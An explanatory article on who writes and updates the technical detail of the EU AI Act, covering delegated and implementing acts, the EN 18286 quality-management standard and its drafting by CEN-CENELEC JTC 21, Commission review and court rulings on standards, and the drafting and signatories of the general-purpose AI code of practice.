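# Who updates the technical details of AI law: codes of practice, delegated acts and standards bodies

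## Why do AI laws leave technical details to be written later?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly state duties in general terms, such as requiring companies to make their systems safe, accurate or secure. Other people then write the documents that set out tests for meeting these requirements. Depending on the law, these people may be engineers on a standards committee, officials at a regulator, outside experts drafting a code, or the AI developers themselves. An engineer checking whether a product complies will usually consult one of these documents before the statute.

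The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the best-documented example of how this works. In force since August 2024, it bans some uses of AI and puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for sensitive purposes listed in an annex, such as identifying people by their faces. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, then amended and adopted it.

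### One duty and its gaps

For example, the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must meet this requirement. Accuracy here means how often the system is right. Robustness means that it keeps working when its inputs contain errors or its surroundings change. Cybersecurity includes resistance to attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples from which a system learns.

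The difficulty is the word "appropriate". Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans for a disease that ten patients in every thousand have. A system that clears every patient would be 99% accurate but miss all ten sick patients. Measured by the share of sick patients it finds, the same system would score zero. Article 15 does not specify which measure to use, what score is good enough, or whose scans belong in the test. It also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but does not list the faults.

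The article does require the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which in practice lets the provider choose the metric. The Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This obligation is weak because it has no deadline and the article doesn't require anyone to use the resulting benchmarks.

Who checks the system also depends partly on documents that come later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, keeps an option for manufacturers in some product sectors to assess their own products, but only after they have applied official standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If those documents don't exist, an outside assessor must check the product. Among the sensitive uses on the Act's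 annexed list, by contrast, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems.

The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill the gaps. Its request covers ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that European Parliament Research keeps up to date, the two bodies had published one standard by October 2026, on quality management. "Appropriate" accuracy still has no official definition, and the duty to achieve it will apply only from December 2027 for systems on the annexed list and from August 2028 for regulated products.

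### Why legislators delegate, and what it costs them

The usual justification is that legislators lack the expertise to write the technical details. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a computing conference paper, describes how the Act lists ethical principles for AI and makes some of them binding. Politicians are competent to choose the principles, but few could design a test of whether an image classifier withstands adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the system err. The people with the expertise to design such a test work in laboratories, universities and companies.

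Another reason is that statutes are slow to change. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and Council had to add one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A pass mark written into the statute could change only as fast as the statute itself. Amending the Act in 2026 required a Commission proposal, a Parliament vote on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June. The European Central Bank, two advisory committees and the data-protection authorities also gave opinions during the process. A delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself, can take effect three months after the Commission notifies Parliament and Council of it, though drafting it also takes time.

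Delegated work can still be slow. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found in 2024 that work on the AI standards was going more slowly than participants had expected, because committees struggled to agree even on what each standard should cover.

A statute with a test method for every requirement and every kind of product would also run to thousands of pages, and few legislators would read it. General wording lets companies find the cheapest adequate method. It also makes agreement easier, because parties that would disagree over a pass mark of 95% can all vote for the word "appropriate".

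The first thing legislators give up is control over choices that are only partly technical. For example, deciding how many sick patients a scanner may miss, and whether it may miss more of them in one group than in another, means deciding how much harm is acceptable. If legislators don't decide this, someone on a committee will, perhaps by writing a formula.

Leaving details to standards bodies also makes rule-making less public, because Parliament debates in the open and much standards work does not happen in the open. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, asked the European Commission which organisations the experts drafting the AI standards worked for, and requested the minutes of one working group. The responsible department replied that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The group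 complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In reply to her inquiry, the Commission described standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity" and said it may not interfere in the technical content so long as the drafters respect the law. It added that it reviews every finished standard before giving it legal effect.

That review is a safeguard, but accountability is still weak. If a standard turns out to be lax, voters cannot remove the committee that wrote it. The committee and the Commission can also blame each other, since one wrote the text and the other accepted it.

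### The New Approach of 1985

The EU was already dividing the work this way before it regulated AI. Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical specifications into its directives, often one product at a time. In March 1985 Paul Channon, a British minister, told the House of Commons that progress had been "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985). The Commission had proposed a different method that January, and the member states' governments endorsed it on 7 May.

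The resolution of the Council (1985) set out four principles of what became known as the New Approach. Directives would contain only "essential requirements" for safety or other public interests, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. Those specifications would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the essential requirements. A manufacturer that didn't follow the standards would have to prove by other means that its product was safe. The Commission intended this approach to halt the spread of "excessively technical" directives for each product.

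For example, a law can require that a toy not choke a small child, and the standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder. A loose part that fits inside the cylinder fails the test.

This legal assumption is called the "presumption of conformity", and it explains why companies follow voluntary standards. The European Commission notes in its questions and answers on AI standards that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts whether a product conforms has to prove that it doesn't.

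Under the 1985 resolution, essential requirements also had to be precise enough to enforce, and precise enough for certification bodies to certify products against them "in the absence of standards". It is hard to see how a certifier could do that with the AI Act's requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy". Parliament and Council came close to admitting this in 2026, when they postponed the high-risk duties and gave the late standards as one reason. They also blamed member states for setting up their authorities late, so the postponement does not by itself prove that the duties are unworkable without standards. Still, requirements this loose make the legislature depend on the standards committee far more than the 1985 design intended.

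### General-purpose models and the two kinds of threshold

A toy or a scanner has a purpose that a committee can write tests for, but a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, doesn't have a purpose in the same sense. The Act defines it as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products.

For the most capable of these models, the Act adds duties to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The legal definition covers a significant impact on the EU market, either from a model's reach or from its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2025). The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on the model.

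Lawmakers then need a way to pick out the models that deserve the extra duties, and most have started with computation. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, for instance a single multiplication of two decimal numbers, and the total FLOP in a training run measures how much computation went into a model. For a language model, engineers commonly estimate it with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

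Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer has extra legal duties. The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must apply stated safeguards. Developers set most of these thresholds themselves, in documents called safety frameworks.

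Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will take. But computation measures danger only indirectly, and better training methods let smaller runs reach the same ability. Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but someone has to design the tests, decide which results meet the threshold, and replace the tests when models become too capable for them. Someone has to keep revising the threshold, whichever kind a law uses.

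### The instruments

The AI Act provides six main instruments for filling in and updating its details. Their authors differ, and so does their legal force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who approves it | Does it bind? | How it is changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission, after consulting experts from each member state | The Commission adopts it; Parliament or Council can block it within three months, or six if either extends the period | Yes | The Commission adopts another delegated act; Parliament or Council can also revoke the power |
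| Implementing act | The Commission | The Commission adopts it after a committee of member states votes | Yes | The Commission adopts another implementing act by the same procedure |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The standards bodies adopt it; the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | No, but following it gives a presumption of conformity | The standards bodies revise it; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation after a formal objection |
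| Common specifications | The Commission, after consulting an advisory forum | As for an implementing act | Partly: they give a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution | The Commission amends them, and repeals them once it cites a standard on the same subject |
| Code of practice | Drafters working under the AI Office, with developers and other groups taking part | The Commission judges whether it is adequate, after hearing the AI Board of member-state representatives | No; signatories use it to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity | The AI Office encourages and facilitates a review |
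| Commission guidelines | The Commission, with the AI Board involved | The Commission | No; they give the Commission's reading of the law | The Commission issues a new version |

Elected politicians have the most control over delegated acts. These can supplement or amend only "non-essential" parts of the law, and only under the articles listed on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, including the one on the compute threshold. Implementing acts are meant only to make the law apply in the same way everywhere. For example, the Commission must use them to set common rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision.

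The European Commission can adopt common specifications as a fallback when standardisation fails. The conditions on its *Article 41* page include a standards body refusing the request, missing the deadline or dealing inadequately with fundamental rights. Even then, the Commission may act only if it expects to have no suitable standard to cite within a reasonable period. The condition about fundamental rights shows that legislators foresaw engineers settling questions outside their field.

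Codes of practice belong mainly to the chapter on general-purpose models, for which the Commission had requested no standards by October 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* page, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, is responsible for getting codes drawn up. The resulting code is "non-binding", according to EPRS (2025), another paper from Parliament's research service, but a developer that declines to sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Guidelines have similar indirect force, because member states must take them into account when they set penalties.

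The voluntary documents therefore have more effect than the column on binding force suggests. For a company deciding how to build a high-risk system, a harmonised standard is likely to matter more than any delegated act, because following it is the surest way to avoid a dispute with the authorities. Yet Parliament can stop a delegated act before it takes effect, while it can formally object to a standard only after the Commission has cited it.

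## How does a standards committee write rules that have legal effect?

The European Commission requests a harmonised standard, a committee of outside experts drafts it, and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission judges the result good enough, it publishes the standard's number and title in the EU's Official Journal. This notice, known as a citation, gives the standard its legal effect.

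The first standard completed for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. ("EN" marks a European standard and "prEN" a draft of one.) Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which is the set of written procedures, records and named responsibilities that keep its products legal. EN 18286 sets out what those procedures must cover.

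### The request and the drafting

The process begins with a standardisation request, a decision in which the European Commission lists the standards it wants and the legal requirements they should cover. Before sending a request, the Commission consults four EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, but it decides the wording itself.

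CEN and CENELEC can then accept or refuse the request. They accepted the first one on AI in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law, according to the committee secretariat's slides in *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). In 2025 the Commission replaced that request with one based on the final Act and moved the deadline from April 2025 to August 2026.

JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies. They write the standards in working groups and settle the wording by consensus, which means that no important group still opposes the text on a point of substance, even if support isn't unanimous. A determined minority can therefore delay a draft for a long time, and vague wording is often the easiest way to end the argument.

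Commission officials attend the committee's meetings without a vote. In February 2026 the European Commission had seven people registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but don't write the text. Experts who ignore their comments risk wasting years of work, because the Commission later decides whether to cite the standard. The Commission says early comments help avoid late rejections, which were common when it relied on outside consultants to review standards.

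Seventeen other organisations have partner or liaison status in JTC 21. One of them, ANEC, represents consumers and has experts in all the working groups. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Such organisations can propose and argue for wording during drafting, but they don't vote on the result.

### The public enquiry and the vote

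The EN 18286 project was approved in October 2024. CEN held a 12-week public enquiry on the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. According to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national standards bodies could vote and comment during the enquiry, while liaison organisations could only comment.

Anyone else with an interest can also comment, but only through a national standards body, because those bodies run the consultation in their own countries. This probably puts some people off. One reader of adamleonsmith's post asked whether people outside the CEN process could get the draft anywhere.

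The draft stays unchanged during the enquiry. The comments go back to JTC 21, whose experts decide which ones to accept. A trade union or a company can only ask for a change, while a national body can also vote against the standard if the committee ignores its comments.

A formal vote follows. By then the text is fixed, apart from editorial corrections, and the national members can only approve or reject it. The enquiry draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists members from 34 countries: the 27 in the EU and seven others, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Neither the Commission nor Parliament has a vote. Voting on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. CEN and CENELEC had agreed in October 2025 on ways to speed up the delayed AI standards, but EN 18286 still went through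 both an enquiry and a separate vote.

Every member must issue the standard as a national standard "without any alteration", so a country that opposed it can't publish a milder version. In Estonia, for example, the national body EVS issues it as EVS-EN 18286.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. Under the enquiry draft, a provider must work out which legal requirements apply to its AI systems and write down a strategy for meeting them. It must also assign responsibilities, control later changes to its systems, monitor them once they are in use and report serious incidents.

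The draft also has "informative" annexes, which give guidance but set no requirements. One describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. A provider could skip that procedure and still claim to follow the standard, as long as it met the requirements in the main text.

The draft leaves the performance of the AI itself largely to other documents. It lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the requirements a provider must meet, but the provider can choose to show that it meets them through harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. CEN gives the example of an AI fall detector maker that uses a method it developed itself after studying the risks. EN 18286 therefore does not specify how accurate a system that reads hospital scans must be.

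CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirms that the standard covers Article 17, which requires a quality management system. That system must include the risk management required by Article 9, the monitoring of products in use under Article 72 and the reporting of incidents under Article 73. But having a procedure for managing risks doesn't prove that a company has managed them well enough, and JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on risk management.

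It is also unclear how much legal protection EN 18286 gives. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI systems themselves, a range that leaves out Article 17. Before the standard's adoption, adamleonsmith wrote that it would "hopefully" give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Either way, a company that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its system meets Articles 9 to 15.

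### How the Commission checks a standard

After CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission decides whether to cite it. It can refuse, but it can't rewrite the text. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after the standard was adopted.

The European Commission assesses standards using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law and avoid interpreting it. It should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce its tests. Its requirements should apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources.

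This checklist suits toys better than AI, because a quality management standard is almost entirely about the company. The draft of EN 18286 has separate clauses on resources and competence. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so it presumably applied the checklist flexibly. The rule against interpreting the law will cause more trouble when JTC 21 finishes its work on accuracy, because no one can test for an "appropriate" level without interpreting that word.

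The Commission checks standards while they are still being drafted. In February 2025, about a dozen officials, including some from its Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft AI standards using the same checklist. They found faults in the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and in how the standards fitted together.

The standards are hard to fit together because they depend on one another. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 took its definitions of "risk", "severity" and "fundamental rights" from prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. At the time, prEN 18228 was still a working draft, and the version in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is dated May 2026, four months after the enquiry on EN 18286 closed. If the experts change a definition in one standard, they may have to correct the other.

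These checks appear to be more than a formality. The European Ombudsman, who had access to internal documents, concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the review before approval is "meaningful" and deals with substance. The Commission has also shown that it will reject a standard.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. The European Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit, but it ruled this one unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. Otherwise, CEN could have adopted it whole, and JTC 21 might not have needed to write EN 18286. That would have saved drafting time and spared companies that already followed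 ISO/IEC 42001 a second set of procedures.

In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, many of which the organisation sets itself. In the AI Act, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm, mainly to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects older applicants. If few of them complain, a company thinking about its own objectives might rate the risk as small. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if the company is unaffected. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess a system's impact on people, but it gives them more freedom than the Act does to decide what to do about the results.

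ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its AI responsibly while pursuing its own goals, whereas a quality management system under Article 17 exists to ensure compliance with the Act. The draft of EN 18286 therefore defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. CEN adds a note that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality includes what customers expect.

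A harmonised standard also may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, and adamleonsmith gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard that does, because it lets a company select measures from a list.

The rejection seems justified, since a company could meet its own objectives and still break the law. Companies can still use the work they put into ISO/IEC 42001, because the draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of the international standard. The case also shows how much power the Commission has over standards, since it could rule out a text that many companies would have found convenient but then had to wait for JTC 21 to write another.

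### Citation and formal objection

Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited EN 18286 with effect from 14 October 2026. Tretow (2026) explains that because private organisations write harmonised standards, the standards gain practical force in the EU market only through such a citation.

A member state or the European Parliament can still object to a standard after it has been cited, by arguing that it doesn't entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The European Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction could, for example, deny the presumption of conformity to companies that rely on one particular clause.

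Neither the objector nor the Commission can amend the standard. If an objection succeeds, companies lose some or all of the presumption, and someone still has to write a better text. The Commission has already approved the standard, so the objector also has to persuade it that it made a mistake.

### The James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org judgments

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt twice in recent years with the odd position of standards, which private organisations write and public authorities rely on. In one case, James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had a dispute with a supplier over stone that had swollen under a building in Dublin. A European standard covered the stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret that standard.

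In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of the legal effects that follow from its citation in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it. National courts can therefore ask the Court of Justice what a clause of EN 18286 means. The Court also said that the Commission subjects the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". It didn't have to decide whether it could strike down a bad standard, or how detailed the monitoring must be.

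The Commission has given different accounts of its responsibility since then. When Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that later complained to the Ombudsman, asked about AI standards, the European Commission (2025) denied responsibility for what the standards bodies wrote and how they worked. In September 2025 the Ombudsman asked the Commission how this was consistent with the 2016 judgment. The Commission replied the following February, claiming a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but still maintained that technical content was a matter for the standards bodies.

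It also listed improvements made since the judgment. Some are real, such as publishing citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation instead of among the notices. But the list includes a handbook on standardisation whose reference number dates it to 2015, the year before the judgment.

In the more recent case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards are part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

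This matters especially to small companies. Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, told Euronews that buying all the standards a law refers to can cost hundreds of euros (Fortuna, in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*). Now that EN 18286 has been cited, anyone should be able to get a copy by asking the Commission. CEN and CENELEC insist that they still hold the copyright, so recipients may not be allowed to republish it.

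CEN and CENELEC finance part of their work by selling standards, and the judgment left unclear who will pay for that work if companies can get the standards free. Fortuna also quotes Olia Kanevskaia of Utrecht University, who said it "remains to be seen" whether the ruling affects the liability of the Commission and the standards bodies for what a standard contains.

#### Drafts and minutes

The biggest open question is whether the public can also see drafts, agendas and minutes. CEN and CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. Their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who said what or whom the speaker works for. The enquiry is a partial exception, since it opens one version of the text to comment.

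The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to documents produced before then. It also says it must refuse requests for those documents because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman reads the judgment more cautiously. In her letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Court took no position on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

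The Ombudsman's reading is the safer one. The Court based its decision on the legal effects of finished standards, which drafts don't have, so the judgment doesn't require the Commission to release drafts. But it doesn't rule out another public interest in seeing them, such as finding out who is shaping a rule on fundamental rights while there is still time to change it. The commercial argument also seems weaker for minutes than for drafts, since CEN and CENELEC make their money by selling standards, not minutes.

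### When the Commission can write the rules itself

The Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce a standard that doesn't match the request or treats fundamental rights poorly. It can do so only if the Official Journal contains no citation of a standard on the subject and the Commission doesn't expect one within a reasonable period.

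The Commission drafts common specifications itself, so it can change any part of them. An advisory forum comments on the draft, and a committee of member states votes on it. A member state that later finds the specifications inadequate can ask the Commission to amend them, an option it does not have when it objects to a standard. The text would also be an ordinary EU act, free for anyone to read and copy.

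The European Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to adopt common specifications for AI. It was worried about the delays to the standards, but preferred to keep helping JTC 21 because it valued a process that reflects current technical knowledge and a consensus among industry and other groups. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

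There may also have been a legal obstacle, though the Commission didn't mention it. When the Commission replaced its first request, it gave CEN and CENELEC until August 2026, so in February they had not yet missed the current deadline. August has since passed with most of the standards unpublished. The Commission could now point to a missed deadline for those subjects, but it would also have to argue that no citation was likely within a reasonable period. That would be difficult for risk management, where a full draft has existed since May 2026.

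Guidance is easier to issue than common specifications, but less useful to companies. A provider that follows common specifications gets a presumption of conformity, while one that follows guidance knows only how the Commission reads the law. If the remaining standards are still missing when the high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027, companies will have to work out for themselves what is enough to comply.

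### How a cited standard changes

Revising a standard takes most of the same steps as writing one. The experts redraft it, national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks the new edition. The citation in the Official Journal includes the year, as in EN 18286:2026, so a later edition would give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it as well.

Medical devices show how this works in a field with many more standards. According to the consultancy QbD Group (2026), the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to reassess standards written under older laws and update them to match current rules and technology. When the new editions were ready, the Commission amended its existing lists of cited standards. On 28 January 2026, for example, the European Commission (2026) adopted a decision that added entries to a 2021 list for diagnostic tests, including a 2024 standard on sterilisation.

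The Commission can also let an old edition and its replacement overlap. DQS, a certification company, notes that a recent decision on medical devices set transition periods before certain older references lose their citation. The overlap gives manufacturers time to adapt, but it also lets them rely for a while on an edition that the committee already considers out of date.

JTC 21 can therefore improve EN 18286 whenever its members agree, but it can't give the improvements legal effect. If the Commission finds a serious fault in the old edition, it can withdraw that edition at once but can't correct the fault itself.

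## Who wrote the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and who can change it?

The AI Office picked thirteen outside experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission published their final text on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for developers to document their models. The copyright chapter covers EU copyright law, including how developers collect training data from the web. The safety and security chapter is about managing systemic risk, so it matters only to the few companies with the most capable models.

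No one can rewrite the code on their own. The AI Office can start a review, but a new text applies to a company only if the company signs it. The AI Office has much more freedom to decide what the existing text means.

### What Article 56 leaves open

Neither Parliament nor the Council proposed codes of practice in its own version of the AI Act. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed untested rules for the models behind chatbots and asked for a form of compulsory self-regulation instead. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act in closed talks.

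The resulting Article 56 says little about procedure and doesn't specify who should write the code. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models to take part in drawing it up, while civil society groups, academics and other companies "may support the process". The article is clearer about the code's contents, which should include ways to identify systemic risks and measures to assess and manage them. It also set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force.

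Legislators intended a code of practice to be used until a harmonised standard existed. The Commission had not requested such a standard by October 2026, so the code is likely to remain in use for years.

### Nine months of drafting

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants and opens a consultation, which brings in 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the opening plenary, held online |
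| 14 November 2024 | First draft (36 pages) |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft (66 pages) |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, ten weeks late |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board publish their assessments that the code is adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce them |

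The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry groups, civil society, copyright holders and academics. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups also needed a presence there, but academics needed only relevant expertise. The OECD, which keeps a database of AI policies, puts the number of stakeholders at over 1,000.

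The AI Office divided the work among four groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, covering its assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance. The thirteen experts chaired or co-chaired these groups as unpaid volunteers. Most came from computer science or AI policy, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. A majority worked for institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montréal.

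The chairs read the comments, decided which to accept and wrote the next version themselves. Unlike the experts in JTC 21, they didn't need consensus, so they could keep a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes they did. This helps explain why the code took about a year from the first call to the adequacy assessment, while EN 18286 took two years from project approval to citation.

The drafts changed a lot in both structure and substance. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for those whose models pose systemic risk. The chairs warned in the draft that it still lacked "the level of clarity and coherence that we expect", and they asked for comments by 30 March. Written and oral exchanges continued after that, but the next public version was the final one, released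 more than three months later.

The AI Office had planned to appoint a chair to coordinate all the groups, but it never did. The chapters came to differ in style and layout, and the Commission published them as three separately authored documents. That made it easier for a company to sign one chapter without signing the others.

#### Meetings with the developers

Model providers had more access to the chairs than other participants did. The AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops, where they could discuss the drafts with the chairs. Everyone else met the chairs mainly in four plenary sessions, where only a few people got to speak, and otherwise sent written comments.

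Article 56 partly supports this arrangement, because it describes providers as participants and everyone else as supporters. Providers are also the only companies that can sign the code, and they know their models best. These are reasons to listen to them carefully, but they don't justify giving a copyright holder or a safety researcher less time to reply.

Any participant could also ask a chair for a private meeting. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, kept a public record of his meetings, available as Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. All the chairs had to sign a confidentiality declaration, however, and until July 2030 they need the AI Office's written approval to disclose details of the drafting.

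#### The AI Office's part in the writing

The chairs describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed "to lead the drafting", in a statement at the front of the *Safety & Security Chapter* (in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk). The AI Office also had plenty of influence, since it wrote the consultation questions, gave the chairs legal advice and ran the timetable.

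Article 56 lists the summary of training data, which every provider must publish, as something a code should cover. The AI Office instead wrote the template for that summary in-house and let participants comment once. This matters because every provider must use the template, whether or not it has signed the voluntary code.

Member states did much less. The AI Board's steering group on general-purpose models was set up only at the end of 2024, when drafting was well under way, and no national authority was ready to contribute. Members of the European Parliament, whom Article 56 doesn't mention, had meetings about every draft.

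The chairs wrote the code and the Commission gave it legal effect, so responsibility for it is as unclear as it is for standards. Unlike a standard, the code never went to a formal vote.

### What a signature is worth

A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 covers systemic risk. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the code that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep their commitments. It can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

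Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, include a warning that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that carried out every test the code calls for but still missed a serious danger in its model would have a good argument that it had complied, but the burden of proof would not shift as it would if the company had followed a cited standard.

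Companies that don't sign the code must report their own measures to the AI Office and are supposed to show why those measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. The European Commission also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

This means that even companies that reject the code are measured against it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reads the requests as showing that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the office is asking for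 slightly more than the Act does, since the Act requires companies that have not signed to comply with the law, not with the code's chapters.

### Who signed

In early February 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories on 3 February, a total that also counted Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which had signed only part of the code.

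A later list from the European Commission has only 21 full signatories. All the large developers are still on it, but eight small signatories, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, are no longer listed. One signatory, AI Studio Delta, is new. The Commission gives no reason for the removals. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have concluded that they didn't develop general-purpose models.

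xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Article 56 expressly allows the reverse, in which a company without systemic-risk models signs only the parts that apply to every provider. It doesn't mention a company that takes on the safety commitments and skips the rest. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, and nobody has an obvious reason to challenge it in court.

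Meta has refused to sign the code. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called it the most notable company to decline as of January 2026, and it isn't on the later list of signatories. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, aren't on that list either. The Act still applies to all these companies if they offer their models in the EU, but the code's commitments don't.

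### How the text can change

The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a review of the code "as appropriate", especially when new standards emerge, but sets no interval. The European Commission has promised a review at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The Commission says the code could also be updated in response to technological developments, changes in the risks or experience with applying the Act. A review doesn't have to produce a new text.

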